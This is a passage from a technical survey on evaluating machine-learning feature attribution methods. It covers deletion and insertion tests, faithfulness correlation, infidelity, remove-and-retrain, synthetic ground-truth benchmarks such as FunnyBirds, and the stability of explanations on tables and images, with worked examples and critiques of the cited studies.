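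Some of the importance in the balanced setting may even be faithful. A network can use a watermark's known pattern to work out what lies beneath it. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. Suppressors occur in tables too. Suppose a medical table has one column for a blood test that reads higher in a warm laboratory and another for the room temperature. A good model subtracts the effect of the temperature. The temperature alone doesn't predict who is ill, but a faithful bar chart gives it a long bar. A doctor who removed it as a spurious feature would make the model worse.

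A highlighted watermark is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, not evidence of one in itself. The direct test is to add the watermark to pictures of both classes, or remove it, and see whether the predictions change. The colour-code problem affects a loan officer's bar chart less, because analysts usually measure each value in a column from the column's average. If the bank recorded "years until retirement" instead of "age", the difference from the average and the column's weight would both change sign, so the bar would stay the same.

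## Measuring faithfulness, with and without a known right answer

A randomisation test gives only a pass or a fail, and most methods pass, so an analyst choosing between two passing methods needs a score. Some tests change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation predicts. These tests work on any model because they don't require the correct explanation. For other tests, researchers build a model or data set for which they can calculate the correct attribution, or ground-truth explanation. They then compare the method's output with it.

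### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion is the best-known test without a right answer. Software replaces the highest-scored feature with a neutral value, runs the model, then replaces the second-highest as well, and so on. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, summarise the result as the average output along the way:

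$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scored features, and a low average is good. Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scored features first, so a high average is good. Both tests use only the order of the features. Changing debt's score from 0.40 to 40 doesn't affect the result, provided debt stays in first place.

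Both tests also depend on the output changing because information is removed or restored, not because the altered input looks strange. The experiments on missingness bias showed that this is doubtful for photographs. Samek and colleagues, who introduced deletion, limited the problem by removing at most 15 per cent of the pixels. Insertion lacks this protection because it starts with a blank picture.

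The replacement value can even determine which explanation a test rates as more faithful, and this can happen with only three columns. The loan applicant from the worked example scores 0.90. SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, ranks her columns in the order debt, years, income. Gradient times input ranks them in the order income, years, debt. The table shows her score after each removal.

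| Replacement value | SHAP's order | Gradient × input's order |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 (mean 0.53) | 1.20, 1.10, 0.70 (mean 1.00) |
| Zero | 1.30, 0.80, 0.00 (mean 0.70) | 0.10, −0.40, 0.00 (mean −0.10) |

Each explanation method scores best when the faithfulness test uses that method's own baseline. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the choice of baseline significantly affects faithfulness scores, and *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) therefore runs its faithfulness tests on images with four different baselines.

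For each explanation method, Gevaert and colleagues checked whether the ImageNet photographs that scored well with one fill also scored well with another. For deletion, the rank correlation was 0.87 between average colour and blur, and 0.85 between average colour and random noise. For insertion, the corresponding correlations were 0.89 and 0.54. They conclude that different fills mostly give redundant information. But their correlations compare photographs, not methods, so even when two fills correlate well, a different method could score best under each.

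### Testing the size of the scores

Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Software removes a random set of features $S$, adds up their scores and records the drop in output. It repeats this for many sets and calculates the correlation between the two:

$$r = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)\Big)$$

The test assumes that feature effects add up, and it needs a replacement value, as deletion does, and enough random sets of features. Gevaert and colleagues draw 100 sets of a fixed size, which is plenty for a seven-column loan table with only 35 possible sets of three, but a tiny sample for an image of 50,176 pixels. When they removed superpixels instead of single pixels, the results became much less noisy, especially on large photographs.

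Infidelity replaces removal with any kind of change. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) gives random noise and a fixed baseline value as examples. If $I$ is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, the explanation predicts that the output will fall by $I^\top a$, each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

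$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\beta\, I^\top a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The factor $\beta$ rescales the scores to make methods with different units comparable. The result depends on which changes the analyst makes to the image. Gevaert and colleagues used two versions, one that moves the whole image to a noisy baseline and one that removes random squares.

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can rank the gradient and SHAP in opposite orders on the loan model, because infidelity tests how well an explanation captures sensitivity and faithfulness correlation tests how well it captures contribution. Lowering the applicant's income by 10 lowers her score by 0.20, exactly the gradient of 0.02 times 10. The gradient therefore has zero infidelity for every possible change. SHAP's scores do not, because they have the wrong sign for income and debt but the right one for years,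 and no single $\beta$ can correct all three. When the correlation test uses average values as replacements, SHAP scores a perfect 1, while the gradient scores −0.35 if columns are replaced one at a time.

### Removing and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, tries to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on data altered in the same way. Hooker and colleagues proposed it, and Katakam (2026) applied it to tables in *AGOP-IxG*. Katakam explained every training row and averaged the scores to rank the columns. He then replaced the top 5 per cent of columns with their averages in both the training and test data, trained a new model from scratch, and measured its accuracy. He repeated the procedure for larger shares, up to 50 per cent. The ranking counts as good if accuracy falls quickly.

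Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. If the loan model uses income and ignores an exact copy of it, a faithful explanation gives income all the credit. But when ROAR removes income and trains a new model, that model learns from the copy and predicts just as well, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. Images add another problem because the shape of the removed area can carry information. If a heat map covers a bird exactly, removing that area leaves a grey hole in the shape of a bird, which the new network can learn to recognise.

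Katakam's results suggest that retraining can hide almost every difference between methods. On the Adult Income data, which had 104 columns after one-hot encoding, the area under the accuracy curve was between 0.394 and 0.401 for all five methods. If accuracy had stayed at its original 81.5 per cent throughout, the area would have been 0.408. Even the best ranking therefore lowered the new models' accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. The spread on a credit-card table was similarly small. Katakam concludes that the five methods find comparably important columns. It is also possible that the remaining columns can substitute for almost any that ROAR removes.

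### How far the tests agree

On images, the tests agree poorly. Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most pairs of tests on eight image collections. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness and the rest for stability and simplicity. Measures within the same group ranked KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP more consistently than random ranking would in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, they did so in only about 27 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. These figures cover all three groups of measures, not faithfulness alone. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one faithfulness test often came last on another.

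Image size seems to affect how well explanation methods do on faithfulness tests. Gevaert and colleagues found that most methods beat random scores on nearly every test with 28 by 28 pixel pictures of digits and clothing. With 224 by 224 pixel photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some tests, while DeepLIFT and its relatives did well on others, probably because the first two score whole areas and the others score single pixels.

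Faithfulness tests can disagree just as badly on tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied two such tests to models of 32 data sets. Faithfulness Estimate correlates a feature's score with the effect of changing that feature, so 1 is best. Selectivity is another name for the deletion test, so lower is better. They grouped the models by accuracy, and the table gives the lowest and highest group averages for data rows that every model classified correctly. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to data columns.

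| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation scores far better than the other two methods on the first test, but all three are practically tied on the second. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the first test because both alter the columns in much the same way. The number of columns, which ranged from 4 to 1,776, had only a weak to moderate relationship with the faithfulness scores. Pereira and colleagues measured different things from Klein and colleagues, so the two studies don't show whether tests agree more often on tables than on images.

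*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the criteria disagree because they test the same standard of accuracy in different ways, not because of measurement noise. The loan example supports this view, since infidelity and faithfulness correlation rank different explanations first even with three columns, a linear model and no noise. Averaging the two scores would only mix up sensitivity and contribution.

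### Right about the data or right about the model

A known answer would remove the need for such indirect tests, but it has to describe the model, not just the data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical data set in which only columns A and B determine the label, but an accurate model relies on C and D, which are correlated with A and B. A benchmark that takes its answer from the data would mark a faithful explanation of this model as wrong.

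Some researchers reduce the risk that a model relies on unintended columns by generating data with independent columns in well-separated clusters. They prove that any accurate model of such data must use the intended columns. Researchers can also get a known answer by measuring how the model reacts to a controlled change. Even then, explanation methods may disagree. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests heat maps in a controlled setting with known answers, found no consensus among them.

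### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds for this purpose. Each bird has a beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and a tail (9). Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. A graphics program draws each bird from a random viewpoint with random lighting and background objects. It can also draw the same scene without the beak, so removing the beak doesn't leave a grey patch or require a second model to fill the gap.

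If a network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would fall outside its training data. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the 50,000 training pictures. When the remaining parts fitted several species, the network was trained to give those species equal probability.

A part's true importance is the drop in the network's output for the species when that part disappears. To get the importance according to a heat map, Hesse and colleagues add up the scores of the pixels in the part. They then compare the two rankings with

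$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation over 500 test pictures. A value of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. VGG16 in the table is an older convolutional network.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
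| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The best result, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. For ResNet-50, no correlation in the table exceeds 0.18, even with only five parts to rank. The methods did better at the easier task of separating important parts from unimportant ones, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.86 on the same network. Training noise probably doesn't explain the poor rankings, because retraining changed the correctness scores that Hesse and colleagues checked by at most about 0.03.

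Hesse and colleagues state that their right answer assumes each part acts on its own. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing just one changes nothing, so the benchmark gives both a true importance of zero. Shapley values would split the credit between them, which the benchmark would count as an error.

### Tables with known answers

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that relatively few studies have tested explanations of tabular models against a known answer. The studies it describes define that answer differently, for example as gradients or additive effects.

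How explanation methods rank can depend on how the right answer is defined. Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations of logistic regression models, using the model's weights as the right answer. On a credit table with 23 columns, the gradient had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the weights, LIME 0.946 and SHAP 0.291. On the Adult Income table, SHAP scored 0.319. SHAP measures contribution, so it would differ from the weights even if it worked perfectly. Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000, which is possible only if the software left out the method's usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

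Katakam's benchmark, published in May 2026, has three artificial tasks with 20 columns, 5,000 rows and three classes. In the linear task, five columns matter and fifteen are pure noise. The sparse task uses squares, sines and one product of columns, and the interaction task consists mostly of products. Katakam uses them to test a new method, AGOP-IxG, which starts from a matrix of gradients $g_i$ averaged over the training rows:

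$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad a = (x - x') \odot (M_K\, g)$$

$M_K$ keeps the strong patterns in $M$ and drops the weak ones. The method is therefore gradient times input, with the input measured from the average row and the gradient $g$ filtered through the patterns typical of the training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the right answer.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
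|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

These scores for tables look low partly because even a nearly perfect explanation could not reach 1. In the linear task, the fifteen noise columns tie at zero in the right answer, while most methods give every column a slightly different score. If such a method ranks the five real columns first and in the correct order, its rank correlation is only $\sqrt{385/665} \approx 0.76$, where 385 and 665 measure the spread of the ranks with and without the ties. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that maximum. In the other two tasks, each class depends on only two to four columns, so the maximum is even lower if the right answer covers only the predicted class, as it does in the linear task.

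A harder problem is that the right answer comes from the formula behind the data, not from the network. In the two nonlinear tasks, the right answer is gradient times input applied to the true formula, yet gradient times input applied to the network scores only 0.40 and 0.43. The networks had learned every training label, including those changed by random noise, so they probably used some of the noise columns. A faithful explanation would give those columns some credit. AGOP-IxG gave them the least of any method, 24 per cent of the total on the sparse task compared with 46 per cent for gradient times input. Its filter may have brought the explanation closer to the data and further from the model. Katakam excluded misclassified rows because of this mismatch, but the same network also produced the correct predictions.

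### One framework for images, time series and tables

FunnyBirds and the tabular benchmarks differ too much for their scores to be compared. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) covers three kinds of data in one framework. For each kind, the right answer is the drop in the model's output after a controlled change.

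For the images, they turned the FunnyBirds pictures into 256×256-pixel white silhouettes on black. Three species became redundant without colour, which left 47. They adapted a ResNet-50 to name the species. They measured a part's importance by setting its pixels to black, then gave every pixel in the part the same true score.

For the time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. They then removed a part from the picture, traced the outline again and measured the change in a time-series classifier's output.

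The table has three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 when

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

A small neural network learned these labels. A column's true importance is the drop in the network's output when the column's value falls by one step.

The models' F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy, were 0.89 on the images, 0.63 on the time series and 0.98 on the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the weaker models don't invalidate the test, because the right answer for an explanation depends on what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

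Their main measure, SIM, treats the true scores $g$ and the explanation's scores $e$ as shares of a total and adds up the overlap:

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

A perfect match scores 1. They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 for a perfect match and heavily penalises an explanation that assigns almost no importance to a feature that matters. In the results below, T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for stretches of a time series, tested in two variants. LORE learns simple rules from inputs similar to the one being explained.

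| Method | SIM, images | SIM, time series | SIM, table | KL, images | KL, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 | 1.903 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 | 1.895 | 2.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 | 1.905 | 1.983 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 | 1.217 | 3.806 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 | 1.551 | 2.315 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – | 1.915 | – |
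| T-SHAP | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – | – | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 | – | 1.204 |

All five methods that were tested on both images and the table did much better on the table when measured by SIM. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the table's lower complexity. When measured by KL, however, only the gradient did better on the table, and the other four methods did worse.

### Does the comparison hold up?

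The gradient's 0.98 is close to built in. The right answer for a column is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

and the factor 0.01 disappears when the scores become shares. The gradient therefore measures almost exactly what the test uses as its answer, much as it did for logistic regression in the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues.

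The other methods, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, all used a baseline of zero, so they instead estimate how much each value contributed compared with a row of zeros. In a linear model with the same weights, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for example, one step in each column has effects in the ratio 4:2:1, or shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. For the row (0.2, 0.5, 1.0), the contributions are 0.100, 0.125 and 0.125, or shares of 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36. A flawless contribution method would therefore get a SIM of only 0.29 + 0.29 + 0.14, or about 0.71. The design makes these methods score lower on the table than they should. On the silhouettes, by contrast, the right answer is the effect of turning a part black, which suits a baseline of zero.

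SIM also has a high floor when there are only three features. Where the three columns have equal values, the formula for the labels again gives true shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An explanation that knows nothing and gives every column one third would score (again as an illustration)

$$\min\!\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac47\big) + \min\!\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac27\big) + \min\!\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac17\big) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac27 + \tfrac17 \approx 0.76$$

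That is more than LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients achieved on average, and nearly as much as LORE. The exact floor varies from row to row, but it is far lower for images. If the important parts cover a fifth of the picture and all their pixels matter equally, giving every pixel in the picture the same score produces a SIM of 0.20. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from the difference in floors rather than from the explanation methods.

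KernelSHAP also used 25 samples on both the images and the table. That is ample for the table's three columns, which have only eight subsets, but a silhouette divided into dozens of superpixels would need many more, as Pihlgren and Främling's experiment with small samples showed. On the time series, KernelSHAP treated each time step as a separate feature, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest as one reason for its score of 0.007. Without KernelSHAP, the lowest time-series score is 0.386.

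The image results have their own problems. Painting an eye black to remove it leaves a hole in the white head, whereas FunnyBirds redraws the bird without the eye. If the training silhouettes had no such holes, the right answer partly reflects the network's response to an unfamiliar shape. SIM also compares the maps pixel by pixel, so a map that ranks the parts correctly but mostly highlights their outlines is penalized. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by adding up the scores within each part.

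Another measure, AUC-Borji, reverses the order of the methods on the images. It measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for guessing. LIME came last by SIM but first by AUC-Borji, scoring 0.932, while the gradient scored 0.500. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's high score to its superpixels, which separate the bird from the background, even though LIME then misjudges the parts.

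The standard deviations of the SIM scores are also odd. The gradient's scores average 0.378 with a standard deviation of 0.427. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means most pictures scored close to 0 or close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with speckled gradient maps. KernelSHAP's standard deviation of 1.210 is impossible on this scale. It equals the figure in the KL column, so it is probably a copying error.

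The study supports two narrower conclusions. None of the six methods run on the silhouettes came close to matching the measured effects of removing parts, which fits the weak rankings on the original FunnyBirds pictures. On a small, smooth table, the gradient matches the effect of small changes in the inputs almost exactly. The study doesn't show whether a given method is more faithful on tables than on images, because the question, the number of features, the model and the score expected from guessing all differed between the two.

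### A fairer design

A fairer comparison could use the same birds as both pictures and tabular data. Every FunnyBird combines five parts, so researchers could also describe it as a table row with columns for beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. One network would learn the 50 species from the pictures and another from the rows. Both would train on examples with missing parts, and a part's true importance would be the drop in the network's output when that part is missing. For the pictures, the researchers would add up the heat map within each part, so that both explanations consist of five numbers.

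They would give each method the same baseline as the right answer, repeat the sampling methods until their scores stop changing, and train several networks of similar accuracy. They would also report how far each explanation gets from guessing to a perfect match:

$$\frac{\text{SIM} - \text{SIM}_{\text{equal}}}{1 - \text{SIM}_{\text{equal}}}$$

Here $\text{SIM}_{\text{equal}}$ is the score for giving every part the same importance. If the pictures still did worse, the number of parts could not be the reason, so the extra difficulty would have to come from the pixels or from the kind of network needed to read them. To measure the effect of the number of parts separately, the researchers could add 50 and then 500 irrelevant columns to the table and repeat the test.

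## Stability under small changes

A stability test compares an explanation with a second one, computed after a change that should hardly matter, whereas a faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model. A stability test therefore doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The change may be to the input, the explanation method's random seed or the model, which a bank or hospital retrains when new data arrive.

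### Measuring how far the scores move

For changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate. If $a(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|a(x) - a(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by the largest change in an explanation's scores per unit of change in the input, among all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Some tables have columns that hold categories, such as "tenant" and "owner", with no values in between. For these tables, they take the maximum over real rows of the test data instead.

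The estimate has no natural target value. For the linear loan model with three columns, the gradient's estimate is 0 and SHAP's is 0.10, because one more year in the job raises that column's SHAP score by 0.10. That change is correct, since a score that measures contribution has to change when the column's value does. The estimate also grows tenfold if a method multiplies all its scores by ten. It is therefore safer to use the estimate to compare inputs under one method than to compare methods, or tables with images.

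The estimate describes the worst case because it takes a maximum. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead scores how much an explanation drifts under small random noise, with 1 meaning no drift. It also adds separate checks for redundant features and for changes over time.

### Unstable bar charts

Explanations can also be unstable when a model has only a few inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on several small public tables. For each test row, they searched for the neighbour within a distance of 0.1 whose LIME or SHAP scores differed most. In a table of Boston house prices, two almost identical rows received considerably different scores. On artificial data with only two columns, both methods gave steady scores for a linear classifier, but their scores for a neural network varied a lot between neighbouring points.

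Some of this movement comes from randomness in the explanation method. LIME, for example, draws new random copies of a row on each run, so its scores can differ between two runs on the same row. If they differ by 0.02 and the neighbour lies 0.001 away, the ratio of score change to distance is about 20, even if moving to the neighbour had no effect. Fixing the random seed removes this part of the movement. A random forest's output also changes in steps, so two close rows can lie on different sides of a step, and their explanations should then differ.

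Tabular LIME has a further weakness that its image version lacks. It divides columns into ranges, a problem that *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out. If one range covers incomes from 35,000 to 45,000 dollars, two otherwise identical applicants who earn 35,010 and 44,990 get the same explanation once LIME uses enough samples. But applicants who earn 44,990 and 45,010 can get completely different explanations, even if the model's output changes smoothly with income.

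In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) measured how often explanations of neural networks are unstable on eight tabular data sets with 7 to 21 columns. They merged the rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP into one explanation per row. For each row, they made about 100 slightly altered copies, kept those with the same predicted class as the original, and averaged the rank correlations between the row's explanation and those of its copies. An explanation failed if the average was below 0.80. They called a passing explanation uncertain if the explanations of similar rows tended to fail. The table shows the results for four of the eight data sets.

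| Data | Columns | Stable | Uncertain | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 7 | 74.6% | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Adult Income | 12 | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| White wine | 9 | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushrooms | 21 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

All 21 columns in the mushroom data hold categories, so even the mildest change replaces one property of the mushroom with another and is not really small. This makes the mushroom result less alarming than it seems for a network that classified every mushroom in the training data correctly. The figures also depend on how the analyst merges the methods. When Vascotto and colleagues averaged the scores instead of the ranks, the unstable share for wine fell from 66.0 to 32.5 per cent. Explanations were also steadier for copies moved towards a typical nearby row than for copies with random noise, which can produce unrealistic rows.

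### Unstable heat maps

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also used the gradient of a ResNet to make a saliency map for a photograph of a dog, which the network classified as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. They then found an altered copy that looked the same and was given the same class with probability 0.7307, but its saliency map was very different. This copy was the worst case their search found, and the search was so slow on large photographs that they ran it on only a few.

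In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; appeared at a conference in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used a larger sample of 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. They explained the classifications with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then moved each pixel value up or down by 8 at random, about 3 per cent of the usual range from 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average, under 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

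Changes designed to disturb the map altered it considerably more, without changing the predicted class. In a photograph of a lorry, for example, the highlighted area moved from the lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Random noise changes the maps less than an overlap near 30 per cent in their top 1,000 pixels suggests. With about 50,000 pixels, two unrelated maps would share only 2 per cent of their top 1,000, so the overlap is far above chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local patches. A person who looks at the whole map may notice little change, but someone who reads off the most important pixels would get a different answer each time.

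The experiment gave steadier maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their view that inputs with more dimensions are more fragile. However, picture size was only one of several differences. The small pictures went through a different network, with an accuracy of 73 per cent, and the overlap measure used the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where chance alone gives 10 per cent.

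### Does the number of pixels explain it?

Ghorbani and colleagues support their view with a derivation. It uses the simplest nonlinear model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through one curve $g$. The gradient score of feature $i$ is $a_i = w_i\, g'(w \cdot x)$. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the score changes by about $w_i\,(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)$. Dividing the change by the score gives

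$$\frac{\Delta a_i}{a_i} \approx (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. The sum $w \cdot \delta$ is then largest when every feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. It reaches $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the relative change becomes

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''}{g'}$$

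Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training keeps the ordinary length of the weight vector, $\|w\|_2$, roughly fixed. If that length is 1, the sum $\|w\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$, which it reaches when all $d$ weights have size $1/\sqrt{d}$. This maximum is 2.6 for seven columns and 388 for the 150,528 values of a photograph.

The derivation doesn't produce the effect that the experiment found. Its right-hand side contains no $i$, so every score changes by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores sum to 1, and after that step this model's map would not change. If $g$ is strictly increasing, any change to the input that changes the gradient also changes the output, because the output stays the same only when $w \cdot x$ does, and then the gradient stays the same too.

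A reordering needs at least two units. Let one unit compute a weighted sum $u$ of the first half of the features, let another compute a weighted sum $t$ of the second half, and let the output be

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + t^2)$$

If each unit has $m$ features with weights of size $1/\sqrt{m}$, some positive and some negative, the gradient scores have size $u/\sqrt{m}$ in the first half and $t/\sqrt{m}$ in the second. At $u = 1.1$ and $t = 1.0$, the first half ranks higher. If $u$ falls by 0.1 and $t$ rises by 0.1, the second half ranks higher, but the output stays at 1.105. Moving every feature by $\epsilon$ can shift each sum by $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$, so the ranking swaps at $\epsilon = 0.1/\sqrt{m}$.

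| Features | Change needed in each feature | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 150,528 | 0.00036 | 0.14 |

If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.00036 is less than a tenth of the step from one grey level to the next. The last column shows that the whole change, measured as the distance between the two inputs, is the same in every row, so the small change per pixel does not confirm that images are far more fragile. If every feature can change by the same $\epsilon$, the total change grows with the number of features. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the distance is 0.026 for seven columns and 3.9 for the photograph. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses the same one-unit model by distance and finds that the gradient's stability depends on the curvature of $g$ and the length of $w$, but not directly on the number of features.

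The right way to measure the size of a change depends on the purpose. People can't see faint noise on a photograph, however many pixels it covers, so a limit on the change to each pixel describes what a viewer would miss. Under such a limit, a photograph leaves much more room for unnoticed changes than a table row does. This does not mean that its heat map changes more for an input change of a given size.

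When noise has random signs, most of the terms in $w \cdot \delta$ cancel, and its typical size is $\epsilon\|w\|_2 = \epsilon$, whatever the number of features. So in the one-unit model, the worst change can be 388 times as strong as a random one for a photograph, but only 2.6 times as strong for a table with seven columns. A few hundred random neighbours therefore come fairly close to the worst case on a small table but fall far short of it on an image. For this reason, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a search for the worst direction to its random tests.

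The dimension argument therefore doesn't explain why overlap falls under random noise. A more likely cause is that thousands of pixels have nearly equal scores, so small changes in those scores are enough to change which pixels are in the top 1,000.

### Is the method at fault, or the model?

Two nearly identical inputs can have very different explanations that are both correct. Suppose a lender rates income and savings separately and uses the lower rating as the score. One applicant has ratings of 0.50 for income and 0.51 for savings, and another has 0.51 and 0.50, so both score 0.50. The gradient attributes the score entirely to income for the first applicant and entirely to savings for the second. Both explanations are correct, because a small increase in income would raise only the first applicant's score.

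With zero ratings as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.25 for each column, for both applicants. They also measure contribution correctly, so neither method is wrong on this model, even though the gradient is unstable and SHAP is stable.

Many image networks use units that set negative values to zero, so their output consists of flat surfaces joined at kinks. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output changes continuously across a kink, while the gradient jumps from one constant value to another. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this explanation of their own results. They think the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

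Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network wants to see every pixel that influenced the output, including background noise that matters in one picture but not in the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the picture needs to see the parts that the model relies on consistently. For this second purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require an explanation at least as stable as the model.

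Vascotto and colleagues offer some evidence that an unstable explanation can mark a case that another equally good model might decide differently, at least on some tables. They trained three networks of similar accuracy on each table and checked whether all three predicted the same class. On a table of home-equity loans, the networks disagreed about 44 per cent of the applicants with unstable explanations and 18 per cent of the others. On Adult Income, the figures were 19 and 6 per cent. On the beans, there was no real difference.

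### Running the same method twice

If the input and the model stay fixed, any movement comes from the method's own randomness. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation 50 times and treated every feature's score as a distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions for two features, their separation is

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

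The separation between two features is 0 when their distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which its $k$ highest-ranked features are all separated from one another by at least 0.9. The analyst can then trust the order of the top $k$ features but should not read much into the order of the rest.

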